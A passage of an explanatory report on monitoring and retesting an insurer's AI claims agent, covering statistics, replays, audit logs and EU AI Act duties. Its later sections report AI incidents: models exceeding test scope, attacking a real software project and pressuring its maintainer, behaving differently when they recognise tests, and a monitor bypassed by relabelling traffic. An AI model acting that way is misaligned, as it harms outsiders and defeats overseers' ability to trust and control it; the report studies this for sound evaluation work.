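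| The agent pays twice or pays the wrong person | That claim and others like it |

A change only has to trigger the tests it could affect. In R-BED, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on. If a component is critical to the evidence, a major change to it invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires only that a person confirm the evidence still holds. A new model would invalidate the agent's 1% error rate, but not a test showing that the payment service itself rejects anything above €1,000. Srivastava concedes that the rules don't account for many small patches adding up, so the insurer might also retest after every tenth patch.

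The second trigger requires a way to detect changes the provider hasn't announced. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that sends a model the same prompts in 800 short requests every few hours and compares the spread of answers with an earlier baseline. They made five kinds of change to models they ran themselves. The monitor detected four at the next check, but a small change to the setting that controls randomness took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

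A cheaper method is to track the probabilities a model assigns to a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) puts the cost at $0.14 a year. Hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers declined to give details when asked.

Both methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at handling insurance claims. They can also trigger too often. At one hosting company, Leshin and colleagues' monitor reported a change at nearly every check, so a customer who ran a full test each time would have been testing almost constantly.

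### What follows a failed test

The insurer should decide before the test what it will do if the result is bad. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the system, and a plan for returning to the previous version. It treats retraining as one option once somebody has found the cause, rather than as automatic.

The insurer has three main options:

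- It can *restrict* the agent, for example by sending all battery claims to an adjuster. If these are a tenth of all claims, that means 1,000 claims a month and about 170 hours of work, or one extra person.
- It can *roll back* to the previous model, provided that the contract obliges the provider to keep the old version available.
- It can *suspend* the agent. All 10,000 claims then go to people, which takes about ten of them. An insurer that has let those people go can't really suspend the agent without leaving customers waiting, so it needs a reserve, such as a contract with an outside claims firm.

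Under Srivastava's defaults, the response depends on the failure. If a safeguard fails its test, the matter goes to someone with more authority, and the system stops if that safeguard was the only barrier. Repeated near misses require a repair. After a repair, the system needs a new test, because the claim that it works is as unproven as the original claim was. For serious risks, someone other than the people who made the repair should verify it.

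Someone must also be responsible for the decision. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) advises organisations to name the person who must find the cause of a decline, and to decide who must be told when a model goes offline. If nobody at the insurer has the authority to suspend the agent on a Saturday, an alarm that day will achieve little before Monday.

### How many claims to check

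Suppose a second adjuster does a blind recheck of 300 random claims from last month and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate that would give a clean result 5% of the time. For n claims without errors, this limit is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Using the exact formula, Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean cases to bring this limit below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

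The same reasoning applies to tests of safeguards. In Srivastava's invented example, a tester tries 25 times to push a refund above an agent's limit and fails every time. By a slightly stricter calculation than the rule of three, the safeguard's failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%. The company had set a maximum of 10% beforehand, so the result counts as unresolved rather than as a pass. If 60 attempts all fail, the upper bound falls to 6.0% and the safeguard passes.

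It takes more cases to tell two low error rates apart. Say the insurer wants to know whether the rate has risen from p<sub>0</sub> = 1% to p<sub>1</sub> = 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The usual approximation for the sample size is:

n = (1.645 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)))<sup>2</sup> / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

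The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives:

n = (1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14)<sup>2</sup> / 0.01<sup>2</sup> ≈ 790

In 790 claims, the insurer would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13. At 300 reviewed claims a month, reaching 790 takes more than two and a half months. Detecting a rise to 3% takes only about 240 claims, or less than a month.

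If, as before, an adjuster's time costs €50 an hour and a wrong decision costs €100, 300 reviews cost €2,500 a month and a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% costs €10,000. The insurer could get its answer in half the time by reviewing 600 claims, but this pays off only if such rises are fairly common.

### Why monthly tests produce false alarms

Instead of waiting for 790 claims, the insurer may run a separate test on each month's 300. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%, even if the agent never changes.

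Errors come in whole numbers, so the insurer can't set the monthly chance of a false alarm at exactly 5%. The lowest alarm threshold that keeps it under 5% is seven errors in 300 claims. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of reaching that threshold is 3.3% in any month, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about one in three. The test is also weak, because at an error rate of 2% only 39% of months have seven errors or more.

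Testing more often makes it easier to mistake chance for a real change. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps recalculating an ordinary significance test as data come in is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing is wrong. Drug regulators face the same problem when they monitor side effects. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration often uses a test designed for repeated checks.

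### The CUSUM chart

One remedy is to carry evidence over from month to month. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from quality control in factories, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. The insurer can keep one as follows:

1. It starts with a score of zero.
2. Each month it adds the number of errors found in the 300 claims and subtracts 4. This number lies between the 3 errors expected at a rate of 1% and the 6 expected at 2%.
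3. If the score falls below zero, it goes back to zero.
4. If the score reaches 6, the insurer raises the alarm.

As a formula, with x<sub>t</sub> for the errors in month t:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − 4)

While the agent stays at 1%, the score falls to zero in most months. At 2%, it rises by about two a month. The return to zero keeps a long run of good months from offsetting a later decline and hiding it.

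With these settings, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 7%. If the error rate doubles, the alarm comes after 3.6 months on average. The monthly test with a threshold of seven errors would detect the doubling in about two and a half months, so the insurer waits about a month longer but gets far fewer false alarms. A rise to 3% usually triggers an alarm within two months. A lower alarm level would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

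### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The other remedy limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, however often anyone checks the results. After each reviewed claim, the insurer calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at an error rate of 2% divided by its probability at 1%. The ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2 for an error and 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, for a correct decision. The insurer starts at 1, multiplies by the ratio for each claim and raises the alarm when the product reaches 20.

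Zhou and colleagues explain methods of this kind as betting. A gambler starts with €1 and, at each insurance claim, bets that the agent has become worse. An error doubles the gambler's money, and a correctly handled claim multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the game is fair, and the chance that €1 ever grows to €20 is at most 1 in 20. The alarm level for a 5% risk of a false alarm is therefore 1/0.05 = 20. The insurer can check the result after every claim, stop early or continue for years without raising this risk.

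The table applies both methods to the same seven months, during which the provider announces a new model on 1 April. The last two columns show the product at the end of each month for a test begun in January and one begun in April.

| Month | Errors in 300 claims | CUSUM score | Product since January | Product since April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 0 | 0.39 | |
| February | 5 | 1 | 0.63 | |
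| March | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | |
| April | 6 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| May | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 5.2 |
| June | 6 | 5 | 2.0 | 17 |
| July | 5 | **6** | 3.3 | **27** |

No month has seven errors, so the separate monthly tests would have missed the decline. The CUSUM and the product since April both raise the alarm in July. The product since January doesn't, because the good months at the start reduced it to 0.12 and left it further to rise. The insurer should therefore start a new test at each known change. Each test adds a 5% risk of a false alarm, so if the insurer expects to run two, it could set the alarm at 40 for each to keep the total risk at 5%. It must also choose the starting date based on the announcement, not on how April's results looked.

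Larger changes take less time to detect. At an error rate of 2%, the product reaches 20 after roughly 850 claims on average, slightly more than the fixed sample of 790. If the error rate jumps to 5%, it takes roughly 130 claims, or about two weeks, so the insurer doesn't have to wait for the end of the month.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that the limit on false alarms holds if each case, given everything before it, has at most the reference chance of failure. The claims don't have to be independent of one another. A run of errors after a storm can break this condition even if the agent hasn't changed, because storm claims may be harder. The alarm is still correct, since the error rate has risen above 1%, but the insurer has to find out why it rose.

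### Random samples and late answers

All these calculations assume that the 300 claims are a random sample. If the second adjuster reviews only claims with complaints, the error rate will be much higher and will be a poor estimate of the rate for the rest. Zhou and colleagues note that deliberately chosen cases can't measure average performance. Such cases can still show that the agent fails on some group of claims, and in their experiments this sometimes took as few as 20 cases.

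The insurer can combine the two aims by sampling at random within each group. Suppose battery claims are a tenth of the total, and the adjuster reviews 200 ordinary claims and 100 battery claims. If 2 of the ordinary ones and 20 of the battery ones are wrong, the raw error rate is 22 in 300, or 7.3%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all claims gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The insurer should use the weighted rate for the agent as a whole and keep a separate chart for each group.

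Missing answers can distort the result even in a random sample. Suppose the adjuster settles 280 of the 300 claims, finds 3 errors and puts the other 20 aside as too difficult. The error rate among the settled claims is 1.1%, but the agent probably found the other 20 difficult too. Depending on how many of those it got wrong, the error rate for all 300 is between 1% and 7.7%. The insurer should report both limits and settle the difficult claims first.

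Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and learning its outcome the blind period, and puts it at months to years for insurance claims. An adjuster can recalculate a payment within minutes, but both the adjuster and the agent may miss a fraud that the police uncover the following year.

During the blind period, companies often watch for changes in the inputs instead. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. The combined signals detected every change that affected the inputs but missed concept drift when the transactions looked the same. No method that uses only inputs can detect such a change, and fraudsters have a reason to produce one. The insurer's switch to the 2025 contract terms was also a change of this kind.

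### What happened when hospitals used these charts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM charts to two commercial AI products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. The researchers replayed stored X-rays from two British hospital trusts as if the products were in service. For each kind of abnormality, the chart compared the number of times the product reported it with the number expected from the patients' age and sex. The researchers simulated 5,000 histories without any change and set each chart's alarm level so that about 5% of these histories would trigger a false alarm.

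Four charts raised an alarm, three for one product and one for the other. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for their number, and concede some alarms may be due to chance. If 20 independent charts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The insurer would have the same problem if it kept a chart for every product it sells. The researchers also had no correct answers to compare against, so an alarm showed a change in how often a product reported something, but not whether the product was wrong.

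The charts covered only one of the two trusts because the system kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. An insurer that deletes its monitoring data after a month can't investigate an alarm that took 3.6 months to build up.

A radiotherapy department used similar rules to check AI-drawn outlines of organs and bones. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* reports one lasting shift, in the outlines of the upper arm bone. CUSUM can also be applied within a single run of an agent. *CURA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and can stop a run or hand it to a person when signs of trouble accumulate. The agent's report that it had finished was a poor guide to whether it had failed. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also uses CUSUM for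 its alarms. Such alarms might stop one bad claim early, but they don't estimate the error rate.

### Who should do the testing

The insurer knows its contract terms, has the claims and employs people who can supply correct answers. Some deployers already evaluate their own systems. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that checks its AI tools daily for technical failures and weekly for trends, partly with control charts. The main weakness of self-evaluation is its lack of independence, since the team that chose the agent may not want to find that it has become worse. Srivastava grades evidence by who assesses the system. I0 is the team that runs it, I1 is a separate team under the same management, I2 is an independent department, and I3 is an outsider with no commercial stake in the result. If the insurer's internal audit department drew the sample and supervised the second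 adjuster, the evidence would rise from I0 to I2 at little extra cost.

The provider can test a new model before any customer uses it, spread the cost across all its customers, and know when it has changed something. But it doesn't know which edition of the terms applies to a given bike, and it earns money when customers accept the update. The insurer can use the provider's results to decide whether to try a new version, but should base its approval on its own insurance claims.

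A third possibility is an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose this in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) for developers of the most advanced models. The evaluator would have roughly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee who assesses risks. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitor skipped it. METR considered this flaw very hard to discover without knowing Anthropic's systems. The second assessment was METR's investigation at OpenAI, which lasted six days instead of the planned two.

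Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence by evaluators, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Periodic visits leave gaps, and a company that knows the date can prepare for it. Visits triggered by events depend on the company to report them. Unannounced visits avoid both problems but are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting and special equipment. Hosting evaluators takes up the company's staff time and risks leaking its secrets, and few organisations have qualified evaluators to spare.

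Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also grow too friendly with them, or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed. US law imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners. Evaluators should also control the text of their reports, and their pay must not depend on the findings. Each of these measures has a drawback. Rotation, for example, means that a new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. The evidence for embedded assessment so far comes mostly from short pilots that examined safeguards, not error rates. A similar assessment of the insurer's provider could show whether the provider controls its model changes properly, but not how many claims the agent gets wrong.

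Customers can help find problems too. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a way for people affected by an AI system to report bad experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. They begin with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained online that the updated model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. OpenAI had not identified the problem in its own tests. But social media mostly spreads problems that are funny or shocking, so a complaint about an underpaid bike claim is unlikely to spread there.

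Complaints don't come from a random sample, so their number can't give an error rate, but they can still show that one group fares worse than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If battery claims are 10% of the insurer's claims but 25% of its complaints, their share of complaints is 2.5 times their share of claims. This may partly be because battery owners complain more readily. If they file at most 1.5 times as many complaints per error as customers in general, their error rate is at least 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7 times the average. The method applies a sequential test to the reports as they arrive. On records of mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

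The result depends on the assumed 1.5, which complaints alone can't confirm, because overpaid customers rarely complain and many underpaid ones never find out. Collecting complaints takes little work, though somebody has to read them and check for organised campaigns. An insurer that collects the complaints itself can ignore inconvenient ones, while a regulator or consumer group is more independent but can't look up the claims. The insurer could let such a body see the complaints, and check a random sample of the claims concerned whenever it finds a pattern.

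## How can the record be used to test the system again?

The e-bike customer's complaint was justified. The 2025 terms applied, and the agent should have proposed €2,000. The insurer now has a correct answer for this claim, which it lacks for most others. If the insurer saves the claim with this answer, it can test every new version of the agent on it before using that version on real claims.

The test should check more than the sum, because a developer might have added an instruction about this one bike. The insurer should also check which edition of the terms the agent retrieved, and add variants such as a stolen laptop whose cover changed in the same year. A single run isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. An agent that picks the wrong edition one time in five would pass a single run 80% of the time, but ten runs in a row only 11% of the time.

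AI developers now turn records of serious incidents into tests. Anthropic built simulated scenarios from the break-ins it had found in its transcripts and made them a standard part of its testing before release. It concedes that it had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Tests built from past failures mostly catch failures of the same kind, and Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

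### Entering each test in the log

Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to include the results and scope of every evaluation. A later reviewer can then find out what the organisation tested, on which data, and which limitations it knew about when it signed off. The insurer's entry for a new version might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 5.3, model identifier, prompt version 31, €1,000 limit |
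| Test data | 500 old claims, 300 recent ones and 20 variants of the e-bike claim, with a hash of the file |
| Method | Five runs per claim, ten per variant; a second adjuster supplied the answers for the recent claims |
| Result | 1.1% wrong on the old claims, 1.4% on the recent ones, no variant failed |
| Known limits | Only six battery claims; one agent working alone |
| Approval | Separate entry by the head of claims, containing this entry's hash |

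Because the approval contains the hash of the test entry, nobody can later attach it to a test with better results. Each payment entry includes the agent's version, so a program can compare the version in service with the one management approved. If version 5.4 is paying claims and the latest approval covers 5.3, the insurer is using a version that management has not approved. A change to the prompt, document index or a tool description can also make an approval out of date.

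The insurer should also log the tests that a version fails. Suppose management accepts any version that gets at most 3 of 300 fresh claims wrong. A version with a true error rate of 2% has about a 15% chance of passing. If the team can test it on five samples and report only the best result, the chance rises to 55%. Logging each test before it starts makes it harder to hide the failures. A team could still run a test without logging it, though the provider's bill for model use might reveal it.

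### What a replay needs

Rerunning a claim from the beginning takes little more than the claim and its documents. A replay puts the system back into a recorded situation, often in the middle of a run, to see what it does next. For example, the insurer might start the replay just before the agent searched for the contract terms.

To test the system again from a recorded point, the insurer needs everything the model had received by that point, in the original order: the instructions, the claim, the earlier messages, the results of earlier tool calls and, if the harness fed it back to the model, the model's written reasoning. The insurer also needs the model's settings, the tool descriptions, the date and the full text of the retrieved documents, not only their hashes. In long runs, the harness often replaces earlier steps with a summary. The log must then include that summary, because it is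 what the model received.

The purpose of the replay determines which model the insurer needs. The insurer needs version 5.2 to find out why that version chose the wrong terms, but the provider may have withdrawn it. If the insurer only wants to know whether version 5.3 would choose the same terms, it can run the recorded inputs through 5.3.

A replay can also depart from the record at its first step. If the new version searches for the 2025 terms, the log contains no result for that search, because the old version never made it. To supply one, the insurer could keep a copy of its document database as it stood on 3 March, or have another model make up plausible replies. The insurer must also replace the payment tool with a dummy, or the replay will pay the customer again.

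*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, limits the problem by regenerating only one reply per conversation. The method takes conversations with an earlier model, keeps the beginning of each fixed and has the new model write the next response. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. According to The Decoder, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. An insurer could hold back an update if it knew only that errors would rise.

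### Why the same situation has to run many times

A transcript records only one of the many ways a run could have gone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised that it was inside a real company's system and stopped. Anthropic then reran the model from that point many times, for up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. Someone reading only the original transcript would have thought the model far more careful than it was.

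Anthropic also notes that even a low chance of stopping adds up over many actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have roughly an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

An investigator can also change one thing between sets of repeated runs and compare the rates. The insurer might replay the e-bike claim 25 times and find that the agent uses the 2023 terms in 15 runs. It could then remove the 2023 edition from the copied database and run the claim another 25 times. If the agent now finds the 2025 terms every time, deleting old editions from the live database will probably fix the problem. If it often finds no terms at all, the fault is in the search.

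### Anthropic's replays with one thing changed

Anthropic calls this method resampling, and used it to find out what its models' behaviour in the incidents had depended on. Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. Replayed from the unmodified transcript, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. The researchers then added one piece of information at a time:

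| Added information | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining actions were limited to reading pages or data.

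Claude Mythos 5 changed its behavior less in response to evidence. When it saw signs that its surroundings were real at the point where it committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11% without those signs. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, about the same rate as without the signs. It abandoned the plan in every replay only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

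A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step. The rate fell to 55% with one step in between and to 40% with three. The insurer should therefore not assume that a rule at the top of the agent's instructions still has its full effect twenty steps later. It could replay long claims with the rule in different places to test this, but a payment service that rejects sums above €1,000 is a safer control.

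These rates are approximate. When the researchers inserted a neutral sentence into the research model's reasoning, it stopped 14% of the time, up from 5.5%, so inserting any text may have an effect. AI models did most of the grading, and Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. A replay that starts midway also gives the model a history of misconduct, which may encourage it to continue misbehaving.

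That last weakness matters most when a newer model continues an older one's transcript. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the decisive point in Mythos 5's transcript, but almost always proceeded when given the research model's transcript. An insurer that replayed only one of these incidents could have concluded either that Opus 5 reliably declines or that it usually proceeds, depending on which incident it replayed.

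Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that each model starts from the beginning. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates would be lower in a fixed environment.

### The UK replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during a test in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs.

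*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's full report, starts its replays from the summary that Mythos 5 was working from. That summary had misleadingly described real people as simulated, so the researchers first reworded it neutrally. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model, and used another model to simulate all the tool replies.

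Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Across all ten models, the attack continued in 42% of runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it.

The researchers also stopped the replays and asked the models about the situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, yet it carried on when the task resumed. Five other models showed the same gap between answer and behaviour. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. So asking the insurer's agent whether it would ever split a payment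 to avoid the adjuster is a poor substitute for giving it a claim where splitting would work.

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios like it and ran eight models on each scenario two to five times. The table shows the share of runs in which a model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and how often the model said that the simulation was making up the tool results.

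| Model | Runs | Attempted the final step | Stated that tool results were made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

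The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the maximum length of text it can process. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 0%, but the model might have gone further where an attack was easier, since it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back.

UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it tested GPT-6 Astra in this way before the model's public release. An incident in July had become a test for another company's new model by September.

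### When the model recognises the test

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from models behaving well because they recognise a test.

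A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may instead do things it would not do to real people, so its rate of such actions in a simulation could be too high. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

UK AISI's researchers recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model recognised the test. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real will eventually do so in a real situation. Mythos 5 had called real people simulated during the original incident, and OpenAI has reported that a model expressed such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A clean result from a model that recognised the test is much weaker evidence, because the good behaviour may not carry over to situations where the model suspects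 nothing. A replay can therefore give the insurer a stronger reason to reject a version than to approve one.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. The Decoder writes that the model doesn't realise it is being tested in OpenAI's method. That is plausible for a single reply to a real user's message, but an agent that works for many steps has more chances to notice that its tools are fake. The insurer could set the clock in its replays to the date of the original claim and make its dummy payment tool return realistic reference numbers. It could also replay 300 of last month's claims with the version that decided them. If the agent refers far more of them to the adjuster than it did in service, the replay differs from real work in a way that affects the agent, and the replay's results for new versions are doubtful too.

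### Why logged decisions make a poor answer key

The agent's own past decisions can't serve as correct answers. The first adjuster's recorded decisions are a poor substitute for the second adjuster's, because they cover only 1,500 of each month's 10,000 claims and some are wrong.

Suppose the agent made the wrong proposal on 60 of March's 1,500 large claims, and the adjuster corrected 15 and approved the other 45. The provider then delivers a new version that would get all 1,500 right. The insurer tests both versions against the adjuster's final decisions:

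| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 60 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Errors according to the log | 15 (1%) | 45 (3%) |

The adjuster approved 45 of the old version's mistakes, so they are in the log as correct answers, and the new version loses a point each time it avoids one. The test favours the old version because that version helped to produce the answers. An insurer that trusted the test would keep the worse version.

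Using only the 15 overrides avoids those wrong answers but introduces another bias, because the set contains only claims that the old version got wrong. If its errors were partly random, the old version might get most of these claims right on a second attempt, and a new version that was no better would seem to have fixed the problem. The insurer should therefore always run the old version alongside the new one. A new version could also correct all 15 but get 100 other claims wrong that the old version got right, and the test would not include any of those 100.

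The adjuster reviews only claims above €1,000, so even an adjuster who made no mistakes would provide correct answers only for those claims. Suppose the agent gets 4% of the 1,500 reviewed claims wrong and 1% of the 8,500 smaller ones. Its overall error rate is 1.45%, but a test on reviewed claims would give 4%. For small claims, the log contains a verified answer mainly where a customer complained.

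Old records can also differ from current use. OpenAI examined whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations volunteered by users, could stand in for recent private traffic. It saw little reason beforehand to expect this to work, since people may not volunteer sensitive conversations and AI use has changed.

### Data collected for compliance

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that data can be accurate for the purpose they were collected for and still not support a claim about performance. By that argument, an insurer's log could satisfy its auditors and still not be good enough for measuring the agent. The paper's example is self-driving cars, and it covers both California's disengagement reports and the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator. The crash reports can be incomplete or unverified,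 and several can describe the same crash. They also don't include the miles driven, which matters because a company with more cars on the road can report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

Dividing by miles solves only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with benchmarks for human drivers. Its result applies to the kinds of roads and conditions in which Waymo drove, and it relied on mileage data that Waymo itself held. They name five ways in which data and claim can fail to match, and each has a counterpart at the insurer:

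| Mismatch | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Construct: the event isn't the quality in question | An override shows that the adjuster disagreed, not that the agent was wrong |
| Exposure: the number of opportunities is missing | Fifteen overrides mean little without the number of claims the adjuster actually examined |
| Domain: the data come from other conditions | Reviewed claims are all large |
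| Capture: the recording process affects the count | One office logs corrections made by telephone and another doesn't |
| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | The team that chose the agent also chooses the test claims |

As a remedy, the paper proposes an "evaluation contract", which states the claim and the conditions the data must meet to support it. The evaluator writes this contract before looking at the available data. The paper is a position paper without new measurements, and it acknowledges that the contract is still only a concept. It also presents operational logs as still useful for finding failures. For example, a single log entry can prove that the agent used the wrong terms for the e-bike, even if the whole log can't establish how often it does so.

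Lin and colleagues warn that some of the necessary information can't be recovered later if nobody collected it from the start. The insurer could easily add a field that records why a person reviewed a claim: it exceeded the limit, the customer complained, a program flagged it, or it was part of a random sample. Claims reviewed for the first three reasons can become regression tests once somebody has established the right answer, but only the randomly sampled claims should count towards the error rate.

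## What do laws and standards require, and how does privacy limit the record?

How much of this the law requires depends on what the insurer's agent decides. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include parts of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). For insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that settles claims for stolen bikes is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that sets health insurance premiums would be.

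### Logs, oversight and monitoring under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and it must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For the premium agent, the provider chooses which fields to log, and the article doesn't require a field for human overrides.

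Article 12 doesn't require append-only or tamper-evident logs. A file that any administrator can edit would satisfy its wording if the system writes the entries automatically. Article 15 of the act requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs, and an insurer that edits its own log isn't an outsider. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

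The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, sets the same minimum for providers. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the premium agent runs on the provider's servers, the insurer may have no log to keep unless its contract entitles it to a copy.

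The act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for insurance, where a fraud may come to light a year later. Providers must keep the technical documentation for much longer, ten years. Insurers and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law may set a longer period for the logs.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires proof that the overseer examined anything, so an adjuster who approves everything within seconds could work under a compliant design. The EU's General Data Protection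 Regulation (GDPR) also lets people demand human review of some fully automated decisions, which may include the bike agent's refusal of a claim.

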